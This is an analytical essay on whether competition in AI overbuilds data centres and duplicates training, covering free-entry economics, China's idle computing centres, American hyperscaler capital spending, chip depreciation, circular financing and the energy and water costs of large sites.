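This assumes that the firms capture the whole value of a success, which they rarely do, because some of it goes to users and some to competitors who copy the idea. If firms capture only half, even a firm with no competitors expects to earn only 15, which is less than its project would cost. No firm enters, although two projects would have been worth having. With these numbers, the right number of firms enters only if they capture between about 71% and 82% of the value. Too many enter if they capture more than that,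 and too few if they capture less.

### Projects that fail together

A second project is worth less if it uses the same method as the first. Suppose the method has a 60% chance of being sound, and each project succeeds half the time if it is. A single project still succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and adds 30. But at least one of two projects succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the second adds only 15, which is less than its cost. A third would add 7.5. No number of projects can raise the chance of success above 60%, because they all fail if the method is unsound.

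Two firms enter anyway, since each expects half of 45, or 22.5. A third would expect 17.5 and stays out.

Firms may also prefer copying when a different approach would be more useful. Suppose the second firm could use an unrelated method with a 26% chance of success. This would add 0.7 × 26 = 18.2, slightly more than its cost, whereas copying adds only 15. But counting half the prize when both firms succeed, the second firm would expect 22.1 from the different method and 22.5 from copying, so it would copy.

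Something like this may be happening in AI. The National (2025) argued that money and researchers were concentrating on large language models built on one architecture, the transformer, while alternatives such as liquid neural networks received much less. If transformers hit a limit, all the largest data centres could be affected at once. Some failures would still be independent, because one developer may have a bad network or a flawed training run while its competitor does well with the same architecture. Many accelerators could also run other methods, so a failed method doesn't necessarily make the capacity useless.

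### Too many entrants

Competition can bring in too many firms even without a race or a risk of failure. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) studied markets in which every firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can sell anything. If a new firm causes the existing ones to sell less, entry is worth more to that firm than to society, because some of its sales come from competitors who had already paid their own fixed costs. Because of this effect, which economists call business stealing, too many firms tend to enter when they all sell the same product.

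Training a frontier model is a fixed cost of this kind, and inference is the cost of each sale. Suppose training costs 100 and serving each unit costs 10. Buyers take Q units at a price of 90 − Q, and each firm chooses its output knowing what the others will sell. These are the results for different numbers of firms:

| Firms | Price | Users' gain | Firms' profit after training | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
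| 1 | 50 | 800 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 7 | 20 | 2,450 | 0 | 2,450 |

Firms keep entering until the seventh brings profits to zero, but the total gain is highest with three. Going from three firms to seven adds 400 in training costs and only ten units of output, which are worth 150 more than they cost to serve. Seven firms are still better than one, because although a monopolist saves on training, it charges so much that many users go without.

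Several exceptions to the result could apply to AI. Mankiw and Whinston noted that variety can reverse it, because a new firm with a different product may create value for users that it can't charge for. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) confirmed the result under broader assumptions, but found that too few firms enter when a newcomer increases its competitors' business instead of taking it. That might happen if a new developer's customers learned what AI can do and then bought from others as well. *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms* (Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero) showed by example that too few firms can also enter when firms aren't identical.

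Business stealing also requires existing firms to have enough capacity to serve the customers they lose. When Anthropic's users ran into usage limits in early 2026, a competitor with spare capacity could serve them without reducing Anthropic's output. New inference capacity is therefore much less likely to be excessive in a shortage than in a glut.

Measuring the waste in a real market is difficult. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts, used data from 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations. It inferred the stations' costs by assuming free entry, under which new stations would open until another couldn't cover its costs. This method would be hard to apply to frontier developers, because investors may fund a developer for years before it makes a profit.

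### Racing for an earlier date

In a patent race, extra competitors mostly bring a discovery forward. Economists disagree about how much competition is best for innovation. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, contrasted Adam Smith's case for competition with Joseph Schumpeter's view that temporary monopoly helps drive progress. In Loury's model, firms invest in research without knowing when it will succeed, and the first to succeed takes the reward. More competitors bring the discovery closer, but each ignores the harm it does to the others' chances, so together they can invest too much.

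A simplified version shows how large the excess can be. Suppose each project costs 13 and takes five years on average to succeed, with the same chance of success at every moment. The discovery is worth 100 when it arrives, and each year of delay reduces its value by about 10%. One project is then worth 66.7 and two are worth 80, because the second halves the expected wait to two and a half years. The second project adds 13.3, barely more than it costs. A third would add only 5.7, but firms that share the prize equally keep entering until there are seven. Seven projects are worth 93.3 and cost 91, so their cost uses up nearly all the gain. The expected wait is about eight and a half months, compared with two and a half years for two projects.

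The result is sensitive to how much harm delay does. Curing a common disease sooner might justify several more projects, but releasing a chatbot six months sooner may not. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri also model the race to human-level AI as an innovation contest and warn that the resulting AI may be less safe, a risk these calculations leave out.

### Lower prices, variety and resilience

Users can benefit from rivalry even when it brings in too many firms. In the example with training costs, going from three firms to seven lowers the price from 30 to 20 and makes users 650 better off. Of that gain, 600 comes from paying firms less for units they were already buying. Someone who cares more about users than about shareholders might prefer seven firms, even though the total benefit to both groups is smaller.

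AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) attributes the 2025 collapse in the price of frontier-grade AI to close competition between the United States and China. It relies on a 2005 study of British firms by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Closely matched rivals had the strongest reason to innovate. The explanation is plausible, but prices would have fallen somewhat anyway as chips and algorithms improved, and the British study can't show how much of the drop rivalry caused.

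Variety is valuable when users want different things. A second general assistant may be nearly useless to someone who is happy with the first, but very useful to a programmer whose work it handles better. Separate developers can also try different training methods that a single developer might never approve. The benefit is smaller if they imitate the leading model.

The resilience argument concerns failures that affect a whole company. A single builder with several sites can cope with a fire at one of them, usually with less spare capacity than separate firms need. It can't protect its users from its own bankruptcy, a mistake in software that runs at every site, or a government order to cut them off. The Bank's *Annual Economic Report 2026* recommends more diverse suppliers for a similar reason, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz interrupted Asian chipmakers' supply of helium from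 Qatar.

Having several companies protects users from the failure of one only if the others have room for them. If four equal firms each use 75% of their capacity and one fails, the other three have exactly enough room for its users, but at 90% they don't. Competitors can also share weaknesses. Many depend on Nvidia's chips, and some rent computing capacity from each other, so two companies' chatbots could run in the same building and both stop if it lost power.

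Some benefits of overbuilding come only after investors have lost their money. EconoFact notes that railways and the internet disappointed many early backers but eventually brought sizeable returns. Newer technology largely replaced canals, however. An AI data centre combines long-lived and short-lived assets, since its buildings and grid connection will outlast its chips by decades.

### When each argument holds

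Whether another inference site is wasteful depends mainly on whether existing sites are full. If users are waiting, the new site serves people who would otherwise go without, whoever owns it. If competitors have spare capacity, it mostly takes their customers, and its only benefits are any improvements in prices, variety or resilience. A site can move from the first case to the second within a year.

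Duplicate training is easiest to justify when success is uncertain and the attempts could fail for different reasons. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a second independent attempt adds p × (1 − p) of the value of success. That is 25% when p is 50%, but only 9% when p is 90% or 10%. Repeating a well-understood training run is therefore poor value unless users gain from having another model. Adding another attempt that is unlikely to succeed is also poor value unless success would be enormously valuable.

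The contest argument is strongest when a developer earns money mainly by being ahead of its rivals, because its spending then reduces the value of what those rivals have built. It is weaker when a better model lets people do things they couldn't do before. Most frontier models do some of both, and nobody can reliably separate the two in a company's revenue.

Firms' incentives also depend on how much of the value they create they can keep. A developer that trains a slightly better version of a familiar model can win customers from its competitors immediately, but one that discovers a new method may see others copy it within months. The industry could therefore be building too many data centres for similar models and spending too little on different approaches.

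## Whether capacity has outrun demand

China has had a glut of AI data centres, and part of it probably remains. The United States has had a shortage in 2026. Either situation could reverse quickly, because builders commit to sites long before opening them and the chips inside lose value within a few years.

### China's idle data centres

The Chinese boom began in spring 2023, when companies rushed to stockpile accelerators after the release of GPT-4. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that builders announced over 500 projects between late 2023 and early 2024. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* gives the same number for all of 2023 and 2024, and reports that over 150 of those projects were operating. It names local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators as the builders. Many of the other 350 or so projects were presumably unfinished or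 never started, so they had no idle accelerators.

The most widely repeated claim about the centres is that up to 80% of China's new computing resources were unused. EMARKETER took it from a March 2025 investigation in MIT Technology Review by Caiwei Chen, who had interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. But AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the figure to Chinese news outlets rather than to these interviews, so it reached many Western readers third-hand. The figure is also an upper limit for the newest capacity, so it can't be used as an average for the whole country.

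A second figure comes from a July 2025 Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail, in which four unnamed sources estimated that the centres ran at 20 to 30% of capacity. Readers can't tell whether the four saw the same data, or whether they counted chips, racks or hours. The report was mainly about centres backed by local governments, so the range may not apply to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* later applied the range only to some western centres.

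The two figures may measure different things, although they seem to match because 80% unused leaves 20% in use. If a centre rents out half its chips and the tenants keep them busy half the time, utilisation is 25%, even though only half the chips are unused.

The existence of a surplus is better established than its exact size. Reuters found that 11 data centre projects were cancelled in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. China's central government was worried enough to order a nationwide assessment. Reuters also found in government procurement documents that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is about $3.5 billion, under 2% of what the five largest American spenders invested that year. It excludes private speculators' money, but the glut was probably small by American standards.

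### Why the centres stayed empty

China's glut of computing capacity began before DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) had described excess capacity four months earlier. China was planning 50 AI computing centres by 2025, but one estimate already put the number under construction at 70. Sixth Tone blames the glut on R1, which led many Chinese companies to stop training their own models and must have reduced demand. Of 144 companies that registered language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training a year or so later.

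Location was part of the problem. The national strategy sent data centres west for cheap power, and western solar projects could sell electricity for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions. That difference matters less than it seems. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, or 7,300 kilowatt-hours a month, so the saving is

7,300 × 0.24 yuan ≈ 1,750 yuan a month

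According to CFi.CN, a Chinese website for investors, an H100 server near Beijing rented for 65,000 yuan a month in June 2026. If the server had the usual eight chips, the cheaper electricity in western China saves less than 3% of that rent, so a western data centre that loses 5% of its customers because of its location would have been better off in the east.

Many western centres also missed the government's target of 20 milliseconds for network delay. A short delay hardly matters to a chatbot's users, though The Strategist argues that inference needs fast connections. Its other explanations are more convincing. Remote regions lacked the fibre to move large volumes of data, so operators had to pay for more transmission capacity. Operators also struggled to find skilled staff and local customers.

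Several small centres can't easily replace one large site for training if some use Nvidia chips and others use Huawei's Ascend, because the two makes need different software. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that few engineers had the right experience, and that many centres were too expensive to run and unsuited to current AI work.

Some owners hardly needed customers. Tom's Hardware, citing MIT Technology Review and industry insiders, describes companies that used data centres to qualify for cheap land or subsidised green electricity, then sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit. Others took loans and tax incentives and left the buildings unused. Middlemen inflated demand forecasts. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments built without considering the market because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms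 to buy the capacity.

Competition between provinces made this worse. Shaanxi wasn't among the regions chosen as national hubs, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Provinces also gave customers vouchers for computing time. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered better terms than poorer cities, so the vouchers may have kept customers away from the west, where the central government wanted them to go. President Xi Jinping eventually asked local officials whether every province had to develop AI and computing power. A single builder would probably not have put a centre in every province, so some of this capacity was duplicated as well as idle.

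### Beijing's review and its plan to sell the surplus

In early 2025 China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, began the nationwide assessment and tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March. It barred local governments from small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that new centres would also need a signed agreement from a buyer and a minimum utilisation rate. The buyer's agreement is probably the more useful test, because a builder can satisfy it before spending the money, while utilisation can only be measured once the chips are running.

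Accounts of the utilisation target differ. The Strategist reports that every data centre should reach at least 60%, and that cities with centres running below 50% may not add large new ones. Sixth Tone describes a goal of getting 60% of the country's data centres online by the end of the year, which is much weaker because the country could meet it with most of its chips idle.

The government also wants to sell the surplus through a national cloud service. The industry ministry has licensed at least 7,000 computing centres, and it is working with the three state telecoms companies to connect them. Chen Yili of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the ministry, told a conference that users would state how much computing power they needed without worrying about which chips supplied it. His slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting public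 centres nationwide.

Pooling would help most where one centre has customers waiting while another has suitable chips idle, but it can't make outdated chips competitive. Chen's promise that users needn't care about the chips is the hardest part to deliver, because someone has to adapt the software for each make of chip. Industry sources told Reuters that the technology for sharing computing power efficiently in real time was still underdeveloped.

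### Did demand in 2026 fill them?

Chinese demand for AI computing grew sharply in 2026. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* traces the growth to coding tools and AI agents, which carry out long tasks. A typical exchange with an early chatbot involved a few hundred Chinese characters, but exchanges now average over 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. ByteDance's Doubao model alone handled more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June.

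Prices rose as well. Zhipu, a developer, charged 83% more in the first quarter than in the previous one, yet its call volume more than quadrupled. Alibaba Cloud raised prices by 5 to 34% in April, and TechRadar's *Alibaba Cloud bumps prices by up to 34% due to AI demand* reports that prices rose most for services relying on GPUs. Alibaba attributed the increase to higher hardware costs as well as demand, so the increase alone doesn't prove a shortage. But if the idle centres could have done the same work, their owners would have had a strong incentive to undercut Alibaba.

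CFi.CN reports that the monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing rose 48%, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 yuan in November. The site isn't a strong source. Its article promotes companies that rent out computing power, and its figure for daily token use, 175 trillion, is lower than the one ByteDance reported for Doubao alone. Other evidence also points to rising rents, but CFi.CN's exact amounts may not be reliable.

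The old surplus can persist despite the shortage. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication told a conference in November. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that supply and demand don't match by chip model, time of use or region. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* likewise uses "compute scarcity" to mean limited access to leading accelerators. On this evidence, the better centres have probably filled up in 2026, while those with old or hard-to-use chips still have excess capacity. It is hard to tell how many centres remain underused without a 2026 utilisation figure to compare with Reuters' estimate.

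Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China as underinvesting in data centres compared with the United States. It also notes that China's new five-year plan replaces mentions of "data centres" with "computing power", which the plan links to the electricity system. A country can build too many data centres of one kind and still have too little computing capacity.

### American spending in a year of shortage

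The five largest American builders more than tripled their capital expenditure in two years. Wachter and Wachter compiled the table's 2024 and 2025 figures from company filings. The 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance, as listed in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except Oracle's, which is Wachter and Wachter's forecast.

| Company | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | 2026, forecast ($bn) |
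|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 785–805 |

The figures in the first two columns come from audited annual accounts, but those in the last column are unaudited. Microsoft's earlier figures cover years ending in June and its 2026 figure covers the calendar year, which exaggerates its growth. The totals also include Amazon's warehouses and other spending that has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending.

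Capital spending now takes nearly all the cash that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft generate. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it couldn't stop spending immediately even if demand weakened.

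Demand looks strong for now. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that revenue rose 48% in a year at Microsoft's Azure cloud and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Alphabet's shares still fell almost 13% in a day after its results, partly because investors were concerned about the cost and partly because its search business was slowing. Microsoft had cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. Amazon's chips that are waiting for electricity also add to the shortage.

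The companies also report large backlogs of signed contracts they haven't yet fulfilled. In spring 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, Microsoft's backlog was $627 billion, Oracle's was $553 billion and Google Cloud's was $460 billion. These contracts aren't all for AI, and their value depends on whether the customers can pay. AI developers are among the largest customers. OpenAI has promised to use about 2 GW of Amazon's chips and Anthropic up to 5 GW, and both need fast-growing sales or more money from investors to pay for them.

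Those sales are harder to check than the spending. Companies often announce annualised revenue, an unaudited figure extrapolated from a recent month or quarter. In early 2026, Microsoft's AI business had annualised revenue of $37 billion, up 123% in a year but less than a quarter of the company's planned capital expenditure. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, though the company said most of its compute went to training, research and internal use rather than to customers. Meta's Muse models need so much computing that the company expects them to become profitable only after efficiency improves more than tenfold and revenue is much higher.

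Rental prices are a more direct test of the shortage. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from about $1.70 to $2.35 an hour by April 2026, although an old chip should get cheaper every year as better ones arrive. At $30,000 a chip, an owner who rented it out around the clock would earn back the purchase price in about two years at the lower rent and a year and a half at the higher one. These estimates leave out the server, the building, the electricity and any idle hours.

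Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, also find that new data centres can pay for themselves quickly at current prices and high utilisation. But this finding assumes that rents will stay at current levels, and builders are now adding capacity much faster than when most of the H100s were sold. The three Bank of Italy economists warn that uncertain demand and short reinvestment cycles could cause trouble in the medium term.

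### What a used hour costs

Companies spread the cost of a data centre over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. Suppose a site costs $40 billion, with $24 billion for chips and $16 billion for buildings that last 20 years. The buildings then cost $0.8 billion a year. If the chips last six years, they cost another $4 billion, and the total is

$24 billion ÷ 6 + $16 billion ÷ 20 = $4.8 billion a year

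If the chips last only three years, the total is $8.8 billion. The owner pays the same $40 billion in both cases but has half as long to earn back the cost of the chips.

Utilisation matters just as much. Suppose the site has 600,000 accelerators, at $40,000 each including their share of the servers and network. Running all the time, they would supply about 5.3 billion hours a year. This is the depreciation for each hour that somebody actually uses:

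| Utilisation | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.14 | $2.09 |
| 40% | $2.28 | $4.19 |

Halving utilisation doubles the depreciation cost of each used hour, because chips lose value even while idle. The full cost rises to somewhat less than double, because idle chips use less electricity. An owner with half-empty halls and short-lived chips has to charge nearly four times as much per hour as one with busy halls and long-lived chips.

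### How long chips stay useful

Alphabet depreciates servers and network equipment over six years, and data centres over seven to 40 years. Servers and network equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the chips' share in the example above. At Microsoft, short-lived equipment made up about 75% of capital expenditure in that quarter, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Misjudging how long a chip will last therefore affects more of Microsoft's costs than it would have a year earlier.

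In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an October 2025 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Kshirsagar argues that six years is far too long and that chips last between one and three. His evidence for physical wear is thin, because it comes from an unnamed Google architect, who estimated that chips running at 60 to 70% utilisation survive one or two years, three at most. His argument about obsolescence is better. Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100, and customers won't pay the old price for a slower chip if enough fast ones are available.

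The H100 went on sale in 2022, and its rental price was rising in 2026. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, where most of the chips are H100s from 2024, could run until May 2029. The lease would be a strange deal if most of those chips were likely to wear out within three years, though Anthropic can leave early. Old chips have so far held their rental value better than Kshirsagar expected.

A glut would test them much more severely. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its owner would rather rent it out for 50 cents an hour than switch it off, so the chip could keep working long after it had stopped covering its original cost. If power is scarce, however, a newer chip could do several times as much work with the same power, so it may pay to remove the old one even if it still works.

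The physical, profitable and accounting lives of equipment can therefore differ widely, and no single number is right for every owner. Wachter and Wachter assume a life of four years for servers and accelerators, which seems a reasonable middle figure for equipment that earns high rents in a shortage and might earn very little afterwards.

Kshirsagar worries most about competition. He argues that if companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, they can report healthy profits while selling AI services too cheaply, and win customers before the true cost appears in their accounts. That could happen, but depreciation changes only when the cost appears in profits. The companies have already spent the cash, as the fall in free cash flow shows, so investors who look at both profits and free cash flow shouldn't be misled for long.

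### What the investment has to earn

Wachter and Wachter use firms' spending to infer what they must expect from AI. They assume that AI investment has to return 15% a year after inflation and that AI capital loses 25% of its value annually, so every dollar of capital must earn 40 cents a year. The $40 billion site would therefore have to earn $16 billion a year above its running costs. If its buildings lose only 5% of their value a year, the figure drops to $12.8 billion, still far above the $4.8 billion of depreciation in its accounts.

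For the industry as a whole, they start with the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. If that was just enough to replace worn-out capital, the companies owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of it. The companies' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Part of this replaces old equipment and the rest adds to the stock. In their simplest model, where firms expand all at once and then maintain what they have, the stock must grow by a factor of

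(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

In the model, the right amount of capital rises in line with productivity, so firms must believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. If the true gain is smaller, the investment loses money.

This productivity multiple can be converted into dollars. A capital stock 2.7 times as large is worth about $1.7 trillion and must earn roughly $670 billion a year before depreciation, of which $250 billion is the return to investors. Actual spending comes mostly towards the end of the period, so less of what it buys has worn out by then. Counting it year by year gives about $2.2 trillion of capital at the end of 2027, which would have to earn around $865 billion a year. Kshirsagar cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies' revenue in 2030 will fall $800 billion short of what they need to fund their investment. The two figures measure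 different things, but both are far larger than any AI revenue that companies have reported.

The multiple depends heavily on the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance when Wachter and Wachter made their estimate. If spending only matched their 2026 figure of $755 billion, the multiple would be about 2.4. Their 2027 estimate now looks quite realistic, since Alphabet expects a significant increase and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders could together reach a trillion dollars. Under the same formula, halving the assumed life of the chips from six years to three raises the multiple only from 2.3 to 3.0.

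None of this proves that the productivity gain is real, because the method assumes that the firms know what they are doing. Wachter and Wachter give two reasons why they might not. Managers could all be too optimistic, or they could expect market shares that add up to more than the whole market, which is the kind of overinvestment that the BIS model describes. They checked the second possibility by calculating the multiple for each firm as if it would be the only survivor. It ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even a future monopolist would need a large gain to justify its spending. If the gain doesn't come, they write, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

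### Circular financing

Some of the money that AI firms receive from customers originally came from the firms' own suppliers. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, a neocloud, in mid-2025, a stake worth around $3 billion. CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips for about $7.5 billion. It had also signed contracts worth $22.4 billion to provide computing capacity to OpenAI, in which Nvidia had also invested. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

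In the simplest form of circular financing, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which pays the money to a cloud company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker records $10 billion of sales and the cloud company records $10 billion of revenue, but no outside customer has paid anything. The developer can use the chips to earn money later, but until it does, the sales are little evidence of public demand for AI.

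Kshirsagar compares Nvidia with Lucent, an equipment maker that offered its customers $8.1 billion of financing, or 24% of its revenue, during the telecoms boom. He puts Nvidia's investments and commitments at about $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue. That total presumably includes the $100 billion for OpenAI, which Nvidia had announced but not paid. Without that $100 billion, the share drops to about 6%. Lucent also made loans, whereas Nvidia mostly buys shares. If a customer fails, Nvidia loses its stake and future sales, but it has fewer unpaid loans to write off.

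Suppliers do lend in other ways. CoreWeave invested $21.5 billion in 2025, including chips it had received but not yet paid for. Wachter and Wachter report that this unpaid part grew 12.5-fold that year as Nvidia and other suppliers gave CoreWeave longer to pay. Alphabet offers guarantees instead, and by spring 2026 it had agreed to back more than $70 billion of other companies' data centre and energy projects, although it may never have to pay most of this. Oracle sometimes avoids borrowing for chips because customers pay for them in advance or bring their own.

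Circular deals are less worrying when the last customer in the chain has money from outside the AI industry. Microsoft and Meta rent from neoclouds and can pay from their sales of software and advertising. A developer that pays with its investors' money is a weaker customer, especially if its supplier is one of those investors.

### The debts of neoclouds and larger companies

Neoclouds have less cash than hyperscalers and usually borrow to buy chips. Suppose one borrows $8 billion towards $10 billion of accelerators, at 10% interest over five years. Its loan payments are about $2.1 billion a year. If it collects $3.5 billion a year in rent and spends $1 billion on running costs, it has $2.5 billion left to make those payments. If rents fall by a fifth, it has only $1.8 billion left, which doesn't cover them.

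A long contract only postpones this problem. The neocloud collects the agreed rent only while its tenant can pay, and if the contract ends before the debt is repaid, it has to find another tenant for older chips. Delivery problems are another risk. When Microsoft revealed in October 2026 that some suppliers were late, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 5% in after-hours trading. According to 聯合新聞網, the shares had already had a difficult few weeks because investors feared that rising interest rates would make borrowing too expensive and that lenders would withdraw.

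Larger companies are also borrowing. Meta raised $29.9 billion from bonds in November 2025, and Oracle announced a $50 billion programme of debt and share sales in February 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $218 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Microsoft and Alphabet have other businesses that could repay their debt.

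*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) also finds that the risk depends on the part of the industry. It describes speculative data centre projects and highly valued private developers as fragile, and the largest public infrastructure companies as supported by real revenue. The paper is about whether share prices have risen too far, which is a different question from whether there are too many chips. Share prices can collapse while every data centre is full, if investors had expected higher profits. But a fall in share prices makes it harder for weaker companies to raise money, and some might then have to cancel orders or sell equipment.

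### Railways and fibre-optic cable

People who defend the spending often point to earlier booms that ruined investors but left something useful. Wachter and Wachter call the American railways the closest comparison. The country had about 9,000 miles of track in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 at the peak in 1916. By 2020 only about 93,000 miles remained, 63% below the peak. Most of the loss came decades after the boom, when traffic moved to cars and motorways. In the meantime income per person had nearly tripled, though not all of that growth was due to the railways.

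Track mileage measures what the public kept but leaves out investors' losses. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of American track went into receivership. Shareholders and bondholders lost money, while the trains mostly kept running under new owners. Britain had a similar experience after the railway mania of the 1840s. Most historians date the start of the Industrial Revolution to well before the first railway lines, although Sixth Tone claims that the British network went on to drive it.

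The telecoms boom of the 1990s was shorter, and its losses came faster. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP. Wachter and Wachter forecast that AI investment will reach 2.4% in 2026, though their figure includes spending by American companies abroad. Between 2000 and 2003, 47 of the new local telephone companies went bankrupt. Their shareholders, their lenders and the equipment makers that had financed them bore much of the loss. Lucent, one of those equipment makers, wrote off $3.5 billion in loans to customers.

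By some estimates, 85 to 95% of the new fibre was unused for years. Buyers got it cheaply after the bankruptcies, which made sending data cheap and helped companies such as Google and Netflix grow. Sixth Tone hopes that China's idle data centres will be reused in a similar way, perhaps by selling cheap computing to local start-ups. This is already happening on a small scale in Zhengzhou, where a new centre reportedly gives local firms free computing vouchers.

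Surplus AI chips lose their usefulness faster than surplus fibre-optic cable. Unused cable can stay in the ground for decades at little cost, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip can't become much faster after it leaves the factory, and an old one needs more electricity than a new one to do the same work. A start-up that bought cheap three-year-old chips after a crash would still have to compete with firms using the latest ones.

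Suppose demand for the $40 billion site collapses as soon as it opens and doesn't recover for five years. Chips with a six-year life would then have a book value of $4 billion and the buildings $12 billion, which together is 40% of the investment. With three-year chips, only the buildings would have any value. A cable that lasted 25 years would still have 80% of its life left. If the slump lasted only a year, the chips would keep more of their value, and researchers who couldn't afford them before might be able to get them at a lower price.

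A new owner could refill the empty buildings with modern chips, but would have to pay again for the most expensive part of the site. Newer racks might also need more power and different cooling than the halls could provide, a problem some Chinese centres already have. The substation, the power plant and the right to draw electricity from the grid would probably keep their value longest.

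## Electricity, water, emissions and local costs

An AI data centre burdens people who neither own nor use it. It takes electricity and water that others could have used, and its power supply usually emits carbon dioxide. Most of this would happen even with a single builder, because answering users' questions would still take computing time. Competition adds to the burden when rivals repeat each other's training. It can also rush them into accepting dirtier power than they would if they could wait.

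### One gigawatt for a year

Take a site with 1 GW of IT power, a PUE of 1.2 and an average load of 80%. In a year of 8,760 hours it uses

1 GW × 1.2 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8,400 GWh, or 8.4 TWh

If efficient gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour supply all of this electricity, the site causes about 3.4 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions a year. Methane leaking from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

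The world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The example site would add 2% to data centres' electricity use. The IEA expected that use to more than double by 2030, to about 945 TWh in its main scenario. The increase equals the electricity use of 63 sites like the example, though some of it will go to ordinary cloud services and streaming.

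The share of electricity use and emissions due to competition depends on how much work rivals repeat. In the earlier example, two rivals that spent half their computing hours on the same training and research duplicated a quarter of their combined capacity. If each ran a site like this one, the duplicated work would use 4.2 TWh of electricity and cause about 1.7 million tonnes of emissions a year.

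When two firms build capacity for the same customers, some of their chips may sit idle. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, so it avoids most of the operating emissions, but the emissions from manufacturing it have already occurred.

The emissions from making chips seem fairly small. Nvidia has estimated that making a board of eight H100s emits about 1.3 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, or about 160 kilograms per chip. A 1 GW site could run about 800,000 H100s, so making them would emit roughly 130,000 tonnes, as much as running the site on gas for two weeks. That leaves out the rest of the servers, the network, and the steel and concrete in the buildings. Even if those raised the total tenfold, it would equal less than five months of gas emissions. A busy duplicate that runs on gas is therefore much worse for the climate than an idle one. On wind or nuclear power the difference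 is much smaller, because manufacturing causes most of the emissions in both cases.

### Water on site and at the power station

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of it. The computing equipment in the example uses 7 TWh a year. If cooling towers removed all the heat this produces, they would evaporate about 10 billion litres of water a year, roughly what 25,000 American households use. A site with air-cooled chillers needs hardly any water for cooling.

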